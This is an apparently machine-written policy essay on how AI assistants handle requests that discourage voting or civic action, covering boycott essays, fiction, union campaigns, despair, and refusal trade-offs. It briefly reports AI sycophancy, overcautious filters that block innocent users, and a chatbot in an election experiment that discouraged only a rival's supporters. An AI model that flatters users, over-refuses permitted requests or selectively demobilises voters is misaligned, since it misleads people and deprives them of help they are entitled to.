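An activist wants to publish an essay under her own name arguing that people should boycott an election because the government has barred the main opposition candidates. The assistant should help her make the argument as strong as the facts allow. It should check her claims about the candidates and, if she wants, point out the best objections, such as the risk that the government will win every seat in parliament.

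OpenAI bans "demobilization" without defining it, which makes requests for discouraging content harder to handle than they should be. The term could cover organising an election boycott, because a boycott lowers turnout, but organising one is also a form of political participation. OpenAI should make clear that open advocacy of a boycott is allowed.

When someone asks whether they should bother voting, the assistant should answer the question honestly. It should explain that one vote rarely decides a national election, that the chance depends on how close the local race is, and that a small chance can still matter to someone who cares about how the result affects others. It should also mention the other contests on the ballot, which are often closer, and the view that voting is a duty whatever the odds. If the seat is safe, the assistant should say so. It should also give the registration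 deadline, so that someone who takes another week to decide doesn't miss it.

An assistant can discourage or encourage people without saying anything false by leaving out half of the relevant facts and viewpoints. OpenAI says it designs its models not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction, which is a good standard. A lecture on civic duty would fail it, and so would an answer that gave only the odds of making a difference.

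### The historian and the novelist

A historian studying the election boycott advertisements of 2016 needs to know who they were aimed at, what they appealed to and how they changed as election day approached. The assistant should help, including by analysing the original text. A novelist may want a scene in which a man talks his sister out of voting. The assistant should give the man strong arguments, because the scene will be poor if they are weak.

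In both cases, the assistant should consider whether the result could be sent to real voters as written. A conversation between two characters, full of their family history, would make a poor campaign message. If the supposed novelist wants 30 short posts addressed to young Latinos in a named city before next month's election, the fictional framing makes no difference to how the posts could be used. The assistant could instead offer to describe the posts within the scene and show how other characters react to them.

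### The employer and the union

An employer may ask an assistant for help persuading staff to vote against a union. Employers can have honest reasons to oppose a union, so the assistant should help write a signed letter to all staff that explains the company's reasons and describes dues and bargaining accurately. The assistant should help the union on the same terms.

An assistant helping an employer argue against a union should refuse to invent facts, write posts in the voice of an imaginary worker, or study employees' messages to find out who is wavering. It should also be wary of saying that the company will never agree to anything the union asks for. An advertiser who says that voting is useless has little power to make that true, but an employer can make bargaining useless by refusing to bargain, so the claim is partly a threat. US law allows employers to predict bad consequences only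 from causes beyond their control, and an assistant could sensibly apply the same limit elsewhere.

### The user who has given up

Suppose a woman who has campaigned on climate change for ten years writes that nothing helps and asks the assistant to agree. Agreeing would encourage her to blame her defeats on a lasting and general cause. This can deepen helplessness, even though agreeing would be easy and might feel kind.

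The assistant shouldn't try to cheer her up with slogans either. It can take the losses seriously, ask what happened, and separate what failed from what didn't. Perhaps the petitions failed but the local bus campaign succeeded. If she is exhausted, it can tell her that she may stop, for a while or for good, without believing the work was worthless. If she wants to continue, a small task with a visible result will probably help more than an argument, because experiencing control seems to protect people better than being told they have it.

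If her message suggests that she sees no point in living, the assistant should respond to that before discussing the accuracy of her views on climate policy. It should ask her directly about suicide, encourage her to contact someone she trusts, and tell her how to reach a crisis line.

### Five tests and their limits

An assistant can decide how to handle these cases mostly by answering five questions. The table applies them to the six requests in which the user wants something to send or publish.

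| Request | Is it false? | Is the sponsor hidden? | Is it aimed at a chosen group? | Is it large in scale? | Would the sender tell the audience the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong polling date | Yes | Usually | Often | Often | No |
| Threat | Not always | Sometimes | Usually | Not always | Often |
| Futility messages for rival's supporters | Not always | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed boycott essay | No | No | No | No | Yes |
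| History or fiction | Only within the story | No | No | No | Yes |
| Employer's open letter | No | No | Yes, its staff | No | Yes |

A deliberate falsehood about how to vote is enough reason for an assistant to refuse a request. Hidden sponsorship, targeting and scale can each be innocent. A dissident may need to write anonymously, a youth group writes to young people, and a newspaper reaches millions. These features become worrying when combined, particularly when the sender has chosen recipients because of how they are likely to vote.

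The last question separates the remaining cases best. The activist wants her readers to know that she hopes they will stay at home, but the campaign worker doesn't, because the messages would stop working if readers knew their purpose. Kant proposed a similar test in 1795, when he argued that a political aim is unjust if it can succeed only by staying secret. Threats need a separate rule, because a person making a threat usually wants the victim to know exactly what is expected.

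An assistant can't know a sender's intent, but it can draft the message so that it names the sender and states the aim. An activist will probably keep those lines. If a campaign asks the assistant to remove them, that request is useful evidence about the sender's intent. A more careful campaign will delete them afterwards, so this approach helps only with careless or undecided senders.

### Is abstaining sometimes right?

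Some philosophers think many people should not vote. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have no general duty to vote and should abstain unless they have good grounds for believing their choice serves the common good. He compares careless voting to pollution. Each person adds almost nothing to the harm, but he argues that people should not take part in a harmful collective activity when they can avoid it with little sacrifice.

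One objection is that the wrong people will follow the advice not to vote. A voter who knows the limits of her knowledge may stay at home, while an overconfident one votes. Another is that politicians may neglect groups that seldom vote, so poorly informed people could lose influence by abstaining, even if they would have voted badly. Brennan can answer that a badly informed vote may not serve the group's interests anyway, but this is less convincing when people know what they need and are unsure only about policy details. Poorly informed people can also meet Brennan's demand by reading up on the candidates before they vote.

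An assistant should explain Brennan's argument against ill-informed voting to anyone who asks and help a student defend it. The argument does not justify discouraging only the other side, because it applies to ill-informed voters of every party. A sender who accepted it would also discourage ill-informed voters in their own party. The chatbot in the American election experiment used a similar argument only on the rival candidate's supporters.

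### Could refusing do more harm?

Refusals could favour one party, either because a model applies its rules unevenly or because one side gains more from low turnout. Developers can test for uneven application by sending the same request to discourage voters twice, with the parties swapped. Anthropic already uses a similar method to compare how Claude responds to views across the political spectrum, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. The bias that comes from differences in turnout is harder to remove, but it doesn't always favour the same party. Pew's estimate for the 2024 election, for instance, suggested that universal turnout would have slightly widened Trump's lead.

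Some refusals to write discouraging content are paternalistic. An adult who asks for the case against voting can cope with hearing it, and refusing would be insulting. But it isn't paternalistic to refuse a campaign that asks for discouraging messages to send to its opponents, because the refusal protects the recipients, who aren't there to object, and not the campaign worker who asked.

Overcautious filters would mostly affect innocent people. Anthropic reported that in the weeks before the 2024 US election, less than 1% of conversations on Claude.ai were about elections, and only a small proportion of those broke the rules. Suppose 10,000 people ask for reasons not to vote, and 100 of them plan to misuse the answer. A filter that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else would stop 90 misusers and 495 innocent people. This is a strong argument for refusing only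 when a request contains specific warning signs, such as a list of opposing voters.

A single discouraging message is usually harmless. If a message lowers its readers' turnout by half a percentage point, it prevents 0.005 votes on average when sent to one person and 1,000 when sent to 200,000. An assistant answers the same kind of request from many users, so it has to choose a rule for all of them. It also can't tell whether a user asking for one message has asked for 500 others from different accounts. Only the company running the assistant can see that pattern, so refusals need to be combined with monitoring across accounts. A determined sender could still run a model on their own computer, so the realistic aim is to make discouragement harder.

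### When nobody asked to be discouraged

An assistant could also discourage people without anyone intending it. It may tell someone how to comment on a planning application but add that councils rarely listen. It may agree with a tenant who grumbles that complaining is useless, because models tend to agree with users. The usage policies are poorly suited to this problem because they mainly restrict what customers do, and here no customer has done anything wrong.

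The assistant could also give a wrong date by mistake. In a test with more than 600 questions about the US midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. When a model doesn't search, it relies on training data that may contain an old deadline. Anthropic reduces the risk with a banner that sends people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a non-partisan service. Refusing to discuss elections at all would avoid wrong answers, but it would leave people without the information they need to vote.

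The incentives are worse when a business controls the assistant. An airline might instruct its chatbot to stress how long refunds take. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override, but its usage policies still forbid businesses from manipulating or deceiving people. A chatbot that mentions every difficulty and omits the customer's right to a refund would break the spirit of those policies, though the violation might be hard to prove from one conversation.

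Developers could look for accidental discouragement by asking a model about hundreds of actions whose success rates are known. For example, if 40% of passengers who claim compensation for a delay receive it, an answer that describes such a claim as very unlikely to succeed wrongly discourages people from claiming. Testers could then repeat the questions with small changes to what the user reveals about their income, race or party, to see whether the answers are more pessimistic for some groups than for others. Even a small bias could matter in an assistant with millions of users.

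An assistant should say as specifically as it can what is likely to fail, and mention any alternative that might work while there is still time to try it. Training it to always recommend action would replace one bias with another, since some actions are useless.
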